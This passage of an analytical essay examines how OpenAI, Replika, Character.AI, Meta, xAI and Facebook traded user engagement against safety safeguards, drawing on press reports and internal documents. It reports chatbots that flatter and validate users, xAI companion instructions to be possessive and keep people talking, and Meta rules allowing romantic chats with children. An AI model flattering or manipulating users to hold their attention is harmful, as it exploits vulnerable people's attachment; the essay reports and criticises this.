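Altman announced on X in mid-October that customers would get more control over ChatGPT's personality and that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations.

That month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He told them that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to the memo that set the 5% target for daily active users.

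This is the closest any published account comes to showing that OpenAI saw its safer model as an obstacle to growth. But nobody has reported whether Turley's message came before Altman's post, or that Turley asked anyone to loosen a particular safeguard. A product team could also pursue the 5% goal in harmless ways, such as making answers faster. It is documented that user complaints and competition worried OpenAI's leaders, but it is an inference that the daily-user target caused the October relaxation.

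Altman's justification was that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and the company had some evidence for this. It reported that its October update had cut undesired replies by 80% in conversations with signs of excessive attachment. But that figure describes ChatGPT's replies rather than its users, and OpenAI's estimates still implied that more than a million people a week showed heightened attachment. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that between 5% and 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. Most of those people will never have a crisis over a chatbot, but the range gives a sense of how many users a more validating model might affect.

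OpenAI tightened its protections for minors and people in evident distress during the same months that it gave other adults more of what they asked for. It began encouraging people to take breaks in long sessions, searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and alerting parents whose children indicated plans to hurt themselves. It was also building a system to predict users' ages, so that it could give teenagers a more restrictive model. Whether this division was reasonable depends on how well OpenAI could recognise adults who were vulnerable but showed no obvious signs of it.

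### Code red

Altman escalated to a "code red" on Monday 1 December. Google had released Gemini 3, a widely praised model, two weeks earlier, and its Gemini chatbot had reached 650 million monthly users in October. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," Altman wrote in a memo to staff, according to *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025).

Altman told staff to put other work aside to improve ChatGPT, delaying advertising, health and shopping agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that he also wanted to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks. Delaying advertising meant putting off a new source of revenue to make the product more popular first.

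Users could expect faster and more reliable answers, more personalisation and answers to a wider range of questions, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT*. Speed and reliability have little to do with flattery. Personalisation might mean remembering that a user is vegetarian, or learning that they like to be agreed with. If OpenAI pursued personalisation by training on users' choices between answers, as the Wall Street Journal reported it had done with GPT-4o, it would risk the same drift towards agreement. Answering a wider range of questions could mean that the model knows more or that it refuses less.

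OpenAI's executives played down the code red. Fidji Simo, who runs its applications business, told reporters that GPT-5.2, released on 11 December, was not a direct result of it (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company had declared code reds before to concentrate on one topic (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says*). Chen's explanation fits the memo fairly well. The code red is good evidence that competition decided where OpenAI put its staff, but weak evidence that competition made the company drop a safeguard.

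This did not bring OpenAI all the growth it wanted. ChatGPT missed a separate target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and subscriber churn was still a problem in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

### Letting users choose a personality

OpenAI responded to complaints about coldness mainly by letting users choose ChatGPT's style. From the autumn, they could pick a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and later they could also adjust its warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI said it had considered feedback from GPT-4o's admirers when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

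If some users wanted only GPT-4o's friendliness, OpenAI could provide that and keep GPT-5's willingness to disagree. In principle, this could resolve much of the conflict between safety and engagement, because endorsement, rather than a warm style, made people more eager to return in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

One remaining problem is that tone may affect what a model tells people. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to sound warm made more factual errors, especially when users were sad. ChatGPT's friendly setting may work differently from their training method, so that result doesn't prove that the setting makes ChatGPT less accurate. OpenAI could find out by running its mental health and sycophancy tests separately on each personality. If the friendly version failed more often, the setting would weaken a safeguard as well as change the tone.

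Another problem is that vulnerable users may be more likely to choose the warm setting. Suppose one user in 100 is prone to becoming dependent on a chatbot, and that these users are three times as likely as others to pick that setting. If 20% of the others pick it, 60% of the vulnerable users will. They will then make up about 3% of the people on that setting, compared with 1% of users overall. A test on a random sample of all users would therefore understate the risk to people on the warm setting.

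OpenAI still treats personality as a large part of what it sells. Altman agreed with a user who wrote that ChatGPT's most distinguishing characteristic was its humanity, according to TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says*. But OpenAI reduced teaser phrases in both GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, which probably led users to send fewer messages, so it was evidently willing to give up at least one way of prolonging conversations. It may also have judged that the phrases annoyed people enough to drive them away.

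### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other old models from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that this came to about 100,000 people, assuming ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. But if OpenAI meant 0.1% of its weekly users, about 800,000 people were choosing GPT-4o on a typical day. The percentage also understates the model's popularity among people who could use it, because OpenAI had restricted it to paying customers. If about 8.5% of users paid, as OpenAI reported in November 2026, 0.1% of all users would be about 1.2% of paying users.

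Some users were strongly attached to GPT‑4o. One compared it with other models that could also say "I love you" and wrote, "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it." While Altman was a guest on a live recording of the TBPN podcast, a host said that thousands of messages about GPT‑4o were arriving in the chat. Altman did not directly address the model's retirement, but said that relationships with chatbots were something "we got to worry about more" and were no longer an abstract concept.

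This time OpenAI went ahead with retiring GPT-4o, citing low usage, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Safety may have contributed, since GPT-4o was the default model when Adam Raine died, and a company facing lawsuits has reason to stop offering the product involved. But that is an inference, and the decision is a weak test of OpenAI's priorities because it cost so little. If all 100,000 people in Quiroz-Gutierrez's estimate had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost $24 million a year, compared with the nearly $10 billion in revenue it had expected from ChatGPT in 2025. Even 800,000 cancellations would have cost about $192 million, or roughly 2% of that revenue. In August, OpenAI knew much less about how many customers it might lose.

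After the model's retirement, business and education customers could use it inside customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI. Developers could still reach it through the API, which lets outside software use OpenAI's models, and some devoted users set up their own versions that way. They probably lost ChatGPT's break reminders and other protections, so the retirement may have made the most attached users less safe.

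### Adult mode

Erotic conversation drew more opposition than anything else in Altman's October announcement, and OpenAI has never released it. In 2021, the company had banned developers from using its models for adult content, after an internal debate about companion apps in which some staff argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. Altman now took their side, writing that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults" and was "not the elected moral police of the world".

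This is a serious argument, since adults can buy erotic novels without proving that the novels are good for them, and a company that refuses to write erotica is imposing its taste on millions of people. But Altman also suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Both the principle and the commercial motive favoured allowing erotica, so the announcement can't show which mattered more to him.

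Critics outside the company objected immediately. Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Mark Cuban predicted the plan could "backfire hard" because parents would not trust OpenAI's age checks. Altman had also surprised his own staff. Hours before his post, OpenAI had introduced a council of eight outside experts on wellbeing, and it said it would ask them how erotica might affect users.

In January 2026, OpenAI briefed the council it had appointed to advise it, and the members unanimously opposed the plan. They expected that erotica would encourage unhealthy dependence and that minors would get around the restrictions. One member, thinking of users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead, and at that point it was doing so despite the members'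 advice.

Employees raised other concerns, including compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material and the displacement of real relationships. *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* (Thubron, 2026) reports that Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president of product policy, also opposed adult mode. OpenAI later fired her, saying that the reason was an allegation of sex discrimination, which she denies, and was unrelated to her opposition. The public record doesn't settle why she was fired, so her dismissal is poor evidence that the company punished dissent.

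OpenAI had technical problems too. It had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when it trained them on data that included such content, they also produced scenes of bestiality and incest that were hard to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting.

The other obstacle was OpenAI's age-prediction system, which at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that would have given 12 million of them access to erotic chats, and even a 1% error rate would have let in a million. OpenAI could reduce the number by treating more doubtful cases as children, but that would restrict more adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were already stuck in the version meant for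 teenagers and worried that they would have to give up some privacy to get out.

OpenAI planned to launch adult mode in December 2025, then moved it to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Later that month, it confirmed to the Financial Times that it had put the feature on hold indefinitely, saying it first wanted to do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment.

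Safety concerns prevailed for now, but commercial concerns probably helped a good deal. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web suggests that this may have been the decisive objection. The order of events gives that reading some support, because OpenAI continued after its council's unanimous warning in January and stopped only after further delays and objections from investors. But the technical failures could also explain the order of events, and OpenAI was cutting other consumer projects that week, including Sora.

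According to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, and ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic content. In August, OpenAI had launched a separate version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17, with stronger protections and learning features (The Indian Express, *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*, 2026). A separate version for teenagers makes an adult mode easier to defend, provided that OpenAI can correctly tell teenagers from adults. A 15-year-old mistaken for an adult would miss the teenage protections and, under adult mode, also have access to erotica.

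## What happened to safeguards at apps that sell companionship?

OpenAI could shelve its plans for erotica and still sell ChatGPT as a tool for work and homework. Companion apps have fewer other uses to sell, and a safeguard may limit the attachment that their customers came for. Replika and Character.AI sell companions as their main product. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added companion characters to products that people already used for other things.

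### Replika removed erotic role-play and then restored it

The American company Luka launched Replika in 2017. By 2020 the app was using OpenAI's language model, and its popularity during the pandemic prompted OpenAI's safety and policy researchers to examine it more closely. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Gretchen Krueger tested how OpenAI's technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, though the reporters don't say which company ended the relationship.

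Replika's erotic conversations continued without OpenAI. Users later complained that ads promising sexual content had drawn them to the app, and collected the ads as proof, according to The Decoder. On 3 February 2023, a Reddit user claiming to be Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's founder, wrote that the ads had stopped and that "the test was unfortunate", Vice reported. Even if the campaign was only a trial, the ads are fair evidence that Luka saw commercial value in erotica, because companies rarely advertise a feature unless they expect it to bring in customers.

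The day before that post, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, after press reports described risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Luka aimed Replika at people over 17 but did not verify anyone's age, according to JD Supra. New users gave only a name, an email address and their gender. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Luka also could not rely on its contract with children to justify using their data, because children cannot enter binding contracts under Italian law. Luka faced a fine of up to €20 million if it did not comply with the order.

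Around the second week of February, Replika companions in Italy and elsewhere began turning down sexual advances. Some replied with a blunt request to change the subject. Luka had not warned its users. One man had spent three years with his companion and "married" her in the app before she started turning him down.

The Garante's order probably hastened the removal of erotica but did not require it. The order covered Italian users' data, and the main defect the Garante identified was the lack of an age check. Removing erotica made that defect less dangerous without fixing it. Kuyda explained the change differently, saying that somebody might one day work out how to offer such content, but that Luka did not see how it could.

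Many users were distraught. On Replika's unofficial Reddit forum, people wrote eulogies for their companions and described the lost relationships as mental health lifelines, according to PC Gamer. IBTimes UK reported that some also said their companions' personalities had changed in conversations that had nothing to do with romance. The new filter may have blocked harmless affection, Luka may also have changed the underlying model, or users who had just been rejected may have read everything else as colder. Forum posts aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, and they overrepresent the most upset users.

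In late March, Luka restored erotic role-play, but only for customers who had joined before 1 February 2023. This was a sensible way to repair the loss, since newer customers had never had the feature, and it kept Luka's most committed customers. But those customers included the people who had grown most dependent on their companions, and emotional vulnerability was one of the regulator's original concerns. Reducing their dependence would have required weaning them off slowly, with warning and support, but Luka had cut them off overnight and then gave the feature back.

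The Italian Data Protection Authority closed its case in 2025 with a €5 million fine against Luka. It found that Luka had committed the infringements alleged in February 2023, and it opened a separate investigation into how the system behind Replika uses personal data. The fine came more than two years after the order and was a quarter of the threatened maximum.

### Character.AI closed its chats to teenagers

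Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users chat with characters that they or other people have created. In October 2026 it had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of two hours a day talking to its chatbots, according to Finance.ua's *Первый громкий крах ИИ-стартапа. Почему Character. ai продают*. That average may cover only the people who open the app on a given day, but it is still many times what the average teenager spends on ChatGPT.

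The company earned little from all this use. In August 2026, its best month, it took in $5.3 million, $2.8 million from subscriptions and the rest from advertising. That was about 44 cents per active user, less than the 58 cents it cost to provide the computing for each one. Subscriptions start at about $8 a month, so at most about 350,000 people, or 3% of users, were paying.

Pressure on Character.AI to make its app safer became public in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had been talking to one of its characters minutes before he died. That month the company added a head of trust and safety, according to Appfigures' *How Big is Character AI* (2024). It also introduced a separate version of its chat for teenagers before the end of the year. BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*,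 a copy of a TechCrunch article, lists further changes, including a tool that gives parents some insight into how their children use the app, notifications about time spent on it, and limits on romantic conversations.

Karandeep Anand, then chief executive of Character.AI, told TechCrunch that these changes had lost the company much of its under-18 user base. Few companies have admitted so plainly that a safeguard drove users away. Anand gave no figures, though, and the real loss may have been smaller. Character.AI relied largely on the ages people entered themselves, so a teenager who opened a new account as an adult would have looked like one who had left.

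The safeguards also had serious gaps. Online safety advocates tested the platform in spring 2025 and logged hundreds of harmful interactions, including violence and sexual exploitation, according to CCStartup. In October, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a reporter after she said she was a child.

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. It limited them to two hours of chat a day, then lowered the limit until it reached zero on 25 November. The company planned to identify teenagers from their behaviour on the platform, and to use face recognition and identity documents where that failed. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and characters.

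*Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company attributed the decision partly to questions from regulators. The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating it and six other companies over how their chatbots affect children, and several families were suing it. California had just passed a law on companion chatbots, and the day before the announcement, two senators had said they would introduce a bill to ban such chatbots for minors. Anand told Mashable that the company was not responding to specific safety concerns and that the ban was the right thing to do while the long-term effects on teenagers remained unknown. Both accounts may be sincere. But the company had known about the uncertainty for at least a year, so that alone doesn't explain why it acted that week.

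Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a good first step but objected that Character.AI had not dealt with the effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent, a mistake Luka had also made. The phase-out lasted less than four weeks. She also pointed out that the design features that encourage dependence remained in place for adults.

It is hard to measure how much the ban hurt Character.AI. Anand expected to lose more teenagers, and thought some would move to general chatbots that still let them talk freely. TechYes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban* reports that he told The Verge users spent a "much smaller percentage" of their time on the features that teenagers could keep. Aggregoctt's *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* reports that the platform had about 20 million monthly users at the time,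 fewer than 10% of whom gave their age as under 18. A year later it had about 12 million monthly users.

The ban can't explain most of the fall from 20 million users to 12 million unless a great many teenagers had lied about their age. If fewer than 2 million users were under 18 and all of them left, about 18 million would remain. The other 6 million left for some other reason or had been minors posing as adults. Character.AI was also changing its service for everyone. It moved to cheaper models built by others, and in 2026 it tightened its limits on free use. 404 Media reported that users' reaction to the new limits was almost uniformly hostile. The 12 million figure comes from the bankruptcy and may be based on a different definition of a user. The ban took effect everywhere at once, so its effect can't be estimated cleanly by comparing teenagers in countries where it began on different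 dates.

Character.AI never reopened the chats, but the company may not survive. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and began looking for a buyer. According to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it expected to complete a sale by the end of November or early December and would wind the platform down if nobody made a suitable offer.

Character.AI's collapse is not good evidence that safety is unaffordable. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the company told the court its business would have been unsustainable even without them. In 2024, before it had any meaningful safeguards for teenagers, the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing, and its subscription revenue never exceeded $2.8 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter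 11 in Delaware* (2026). The teenage ban may have increased the losses, or slightly reduced them, since most users cost more than they brought in.

A new owner could loosen the rules. Dozens of state attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court in October to make sure that any sale dealt with child safety and age checks.

### Meta allowed romantic talk with minors

Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it doesn't need its characters to sell subscriptions, but it gains when people spend longer on its platforms. It has also worked on chatbots that message users first to revive conversations they had dropped. Unlike a manipulative goodbye, which can only delay someone's departure, these messages reach people after they have left.

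Some of Meta's safety staff objected before the company released its companion characters in early 2024. Their emails and messages became public in January 2026, when New Mexico's attorney general filed them in a lawsuit against the company. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to create romantic characters under the age of 18 for adults. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

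The documents give a mixed account of how far Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted to restrict the chatbots. One employee relayed that he wanted to block explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and to stop adults from having romantic chats with underage characters. But according to the summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, he also wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to present its policy in terms of choice and non-censorship. In March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a parental control to turn the chatbots off, but that the AI group's leaders had refused and attributed the decision to Zuckerberg.

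Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the state of cherry-picking. In posts reproduced in Daring Fireball's *Meta’s Response to Reuters Report on ‘Romance AI Chatbots’ for Teenagers* (2026), he also argued that the Reuters headline contradicted its own story, which describes Zuckerberg asking for a block on explicit chats. Stone has a point about explicit chats. The state's evidence on parental controls is stronger but second-hand, because an employee was repeating what the AI group's leaders said Zuckerberg had decided. None of the documents the state cited contains a message written by Zuckerberg.

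The documents also don't show that engagement was the reason. The recorded argument was about censorship, which an executive might sincerely care about. But Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the characters. He asked whether Meta really wanted its products to be known for that, and predicted a backlash. His warning, which involved both commercial motives, popularity and reputation, came more than a year before the backlash did.

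Meta's rulebook of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though it prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, along with its chief ethicist. Reuters obtained the document in August 2025, and Global News carried the agency's report as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

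Staff and contractors used these rules when they built and trained Meta's chatbots. The rules set a minimum standard rather than an ideal. If the people who score a model's answers must treat a flirtatious reply to a child as acceptable, the reply loses no points for safety, and whether the model learns to write more such replies depends on what else the company rewards. Reuters did not report how Meta weighted its reward signals, so outsiders cannot tell how much flirting the rules produced.

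Stone called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies. They had passed several departments and went uncorrected until a journalist asked about them, though a mistake in a 200-page document is believable. Meta then removed them within weeks. The day after Reuters published its report, Hawley demanded that the company preserve its records for a Senate investigation (*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, 2025).

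By October 2025 Meta had announced controls that would let parents block their children's chats with AI characters, about 19 months after staff wrote that they had lost the argument for such controls. In January 2026, before the controls were fully available, it removed teenagers' access to the characters until it could build a new version. The New Mexico case was due to go to trial the following month. Meta described the removal as a pause, so whether the protection lasts will depend on what the new characters are like.

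### xAI told its companions to hold people's attention

xAI can't easily claim, as the other companies can, that attachment developed as a side effect of a friendly or entertaining character, because the instructions for its companions have become public. Musk left his US government post in May 2025 and began spending much of his time at xAI's offices, where he wanted to make its chatbot, Grok, more popular. In July, xAI released Ani, a flirtatious anime-style character. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that the Washington Post later obtained and verified the source code.

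The code instructed Ani to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and to be extremely jealous and possessive. The instructions for another companion called for a connection that would leave users "breathless and wanting more right now". A third had to add a question or a random story whenever the conversation stalled. People clearly wrote these tactics into the instructions, whereas it is not clear that anyone did so for the manipulative goodbyes of other companion apps.

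Two people told the Post that in repeated meetings Musk promoted a new metric called "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to Grok. An instruction to revive a stalled conversation should raise that number almost by definition. But Siddiqui and colleagues do not report that anyone wrote the companions' instructions in order to raise it, so the link is an inference, though a reasonable one. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's questions.

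Ani was instructed to be possessive of the user, which puts pressure on someone to stay in when they are deciding whether to spend the evening with friends. A defender could say that adults chose her knowing what she was, and that jealous lovers are stock characters in fiction. Readers of romantic novels don't usually need protecting from such characters, but those characters aren't possessive of the reader. Ani's possessiveness might also be bad for business, since needy goodbyes put people off in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, although those people had not sought out a companion who behaved that way.

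xAI also loosened a safeguard in its training. It had originally told staff on several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed data, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 that protocol had changed. Employees trained Grok's audio system on sexually explicit conversations, and the company's recruiters had instructions to ask candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit work. For most of the year, the team responsible for preventing major harms, such as help with cyberweapons, had only two or three members.

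Regulators got involved because of the images Grok produced. Users had been asking it to "undress" photographs of real people since the spring of 2025, and a complaint about this on X, Musk's social network, got more than 27 million views in June. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that Grok's image tools could produce illegal images of children or celebrities. In December, X made Grok's image editing available to everyone with an account. Grok then produced an estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit. California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission all opened investigations.

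In January 2026, xAI restricted image generation to paying accounts, and X and xAI said they would block sexualised edits of real people where these were illegal. The Post found that users in the United States could still make them in the Grok app. xAI also began recruiting more safety staff. None of these changes affected the companions' instructions to keep people talking, and the reported investigations were about images rather than users' attachment to companions.

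Grok's worldwide daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period of December, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower. The scandal's publicity, the editing tool or Grok's new model could explain the increase. It is weak evidence of whether Ani, by then six months old, had kept users coming back.

### What made each company act, and how quickly

Each of the main safety changes came after outside pressure. The delay ranged from about two weeks to two years, depending partly on when one starts counting.

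| Company and change | Pressure just before it | How long it took | Later reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika removed erotic role-play | Italian regulator's order | About two weeks after the order | Yes, for existing customers, about six weeks later |
| Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s | Lawsuits, regulators' questions and a proposed federal ban | 13 months after Garcia sued | No, but the company is for sale |
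| Meta deleted rules allowing romantic talk with children | Questions from Reuters | Within weeks of the questions, and 19 months after staff objected to underage romantic characters | No |
| Meta removed teenagers' access to AI characters | Press reports, senators' demands and an approaching trial | Two years after the same objections | Meta plans a new version |
| xAI limited sexualised images of real people | Public outrage and regulators' scrutiny | About seven months after the complaint on X that went viral | No, but the limit applies only where the images are illegal |

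Companies responded most quickly to the regulator and the reporters, who each presented an immediate problem with an obvious remedy. Luka stood to lose access to Italian users' data, and reporters were about to publish an indefensible sentence that Meta could delete. The lawsuits against Character.AI took longer to have their full effect because courts work slowly and the company spent the intervening year on smaller measures that it may have hoped would be enough.

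Internal warnings had a worse record. Meta's safety staff objected to underage romantic characters in January 2024, and X's safety teams warned managers about images before the scandal. In both cases the company acted only after outsiders noticed. But this evidence is biased, because companies don't announce the features they abandoned after a tester objected, and journalists seldom hear about warnings that managers acted on. Internal objections may succeed more often than these four histories suggest, but they clearly failed on some of the most serious risks.

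How much a safeguard cost the company may also explain whether it lasted. Luka removed a feature that existing customers had paid for and loved, then restored it within weeks. Character.AI removed its core product from a group that made up less than a tenth of its declared users, and it kept to its decision. Two companies can only suggest a pattern, and their legal risks also differed. To reverse its decision, Character.AI would have had to reopen its chats to children while families were suing it over children's deaths.

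The lasting safeguards mostly protect minors or restrict sexual content. Regulators and journalists can recognise a 14-year-old's romantic chat with a companion as a problem, and almost nobody will defend it. An adult who talks to a companion for four hours a night and has stopped seeing friends is a much harder case, because the adult may want that. Luka briefly took a feature away from such users, then restored it. The three other companies did little about adults' attachment to their companions, and xAI wrote instructions to deepen it.

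## What does Facebook's record show about safety changes that cost engagement?

Meta was weighing safeguards against engagement on Facebook years before it released companion characters. Many of Facebook's internal documents are now public, and one of its experiments ran for two years. In 2026, American courts began to hold the company financially liable for its choices. No chatbot company has a record this long. How far it applies to chatbots depends on how closely a feed of other people's posts resembles a chatbot.

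### How the 2018 ranking rewarded anger

Facebook's News Feed scores each post and shows the highest-scoring ones first. In January 2018, Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour interaction between friends and family over passive viewing, especially of video. Research had linked passive viewing to worse wellbeing. He told users he expected the change to reduce their time on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed that year, describes a less public motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

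Facebook called the new goal "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and measured it in points. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare with no added text was worth five, and a significant comment was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

A photo of a new puppy that got 100 likes and nothing else would earn 100 points. A post insulting a political party that got 20 likes, 10 angry reactions and five long comments from people arguing about it would earn 20 + 50 + 150 = 220 points before the multipliers. The second post would earn more than twice as many points, even though far fewer people responded to it and many of them were annoyed by it.

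Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But in tests that August, the change slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of people who used Facebook each day, an engagement metric the company cared about more than time spent.

Facebook's researchers soon reported side effects. In a 2019 report, they wrote that one Polish party's social media team had raised its share of negative posts from 50% to 80% and blamed the new ranking. Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Data scientists found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Many users they surveyed in the summer of 2018 felt that the quality of their feeds had fallen.

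The parties had an obvious reason to blame an algorithm for their own negativity. Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing since long before Facebook existed. Experiments during the 2020 election partly support him. When researchers removed reshared posts from some people's feeds, those people saw much less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. But neither this change nor the others the researchers tried had a substantive effect on polarisation, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*.

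An experiment like this changes individual users' feeds but not what political parties post, so it can't show whether the ranking made politicians nastier, which was the complaint from Poland and Spain.

### When integrity work met an engagement test

Facebook's integrity teams, which work to reduce harmful or misleading content and behaviour, proposed several changes to the ranking. The documents show what happened to some of them.

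The simplest case is the weight Facebook gave to emoji reactions. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post report on the internal documents, traces that weight year by year.

| When | What an emoji reaction was worth |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Five likes |
| 2018 | Four likes |
| 2019 | Still four, after managers blocked proposals to cut the value of "angry" |
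| 2020 | One and a half likes |
| From September 2020 | Nothing for "angry", two likes for "love" and "sad" |

Staff suspected early on that giving angry reactions extra weight would favour spam and abuse. In 2019, data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on toxic posts and misinformation. When Facebook finally set the weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and they were just as active as before.

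Removing the weight on "angry" reactions didn't reduce engagement, which isn't very surprising because those reactions were rare. People clicked "angry" about 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, the angry clicks would have earned only about 3% as many points as the likes. They mattered because they were concentrated on the worst posts. Facebook kept this harmful weight for about three years, but it isn't clear that it did so to protect engagement. A staffer wrote that "the voice of caution won out" because managers did not want to treat one emotion differently from another.

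Another safeguard failed for posts with very high scores. When Facebook's systems classified a post as bad, they could cut its score in half. A typical post scored a few hundred, so this usually pushed it far down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit, and that a few reached a billion, which was enough to keep a post at the top even after its score was halved.

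Engagement was more clearly the obstacle when the integrity team tried to limit reshares. In April 2019, a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the person who wrote them. The team later focused on a part of the formula that boosted posts the algorithm predicted would collect comments and shares as they passed from person to person. Facebook removed this boost for political and health posts in the spring of 2020, after tests showed that this reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change. She wrote to colleagues that he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

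This is Stepanov's account of what Zuckerberg said, but she wrote it at the time, for people who had to act on it. It also shows that Facebook would accept a loss of engagement in some areas. The company had already made the change for the two subjects where false posts seemed most dangerous, and was making it in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that any algorithm risks promoting objectionable content, and that the integrity team existed to reduce that risk. In 2021, after criticism over the storming of the US Capitol, Facebook began giving less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

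The clearest example came in November 2020. Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that the posts that reached the most people were more likely to be bad. Engineers trained a model to predict these answers and moved posts it rated as bad lower in the feed. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that people then saw fewer of these posts, but also opened Facebook less often. The engineers wrote that the results were good except for the fall in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach". In a second experiment, they demoted more posts, but each less strongly. People saw more objectionable posts than in the first experiment, but sessions did not fall, and Facebook approved this version.

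Facebook did adopt the safeguard, but at a strength that no longer reduced sessions. A company that treats any measurable loss of engagement as a reason to weaken a safeguard will tolerate less loss as it grows, because larger tests can detect smaller losses.

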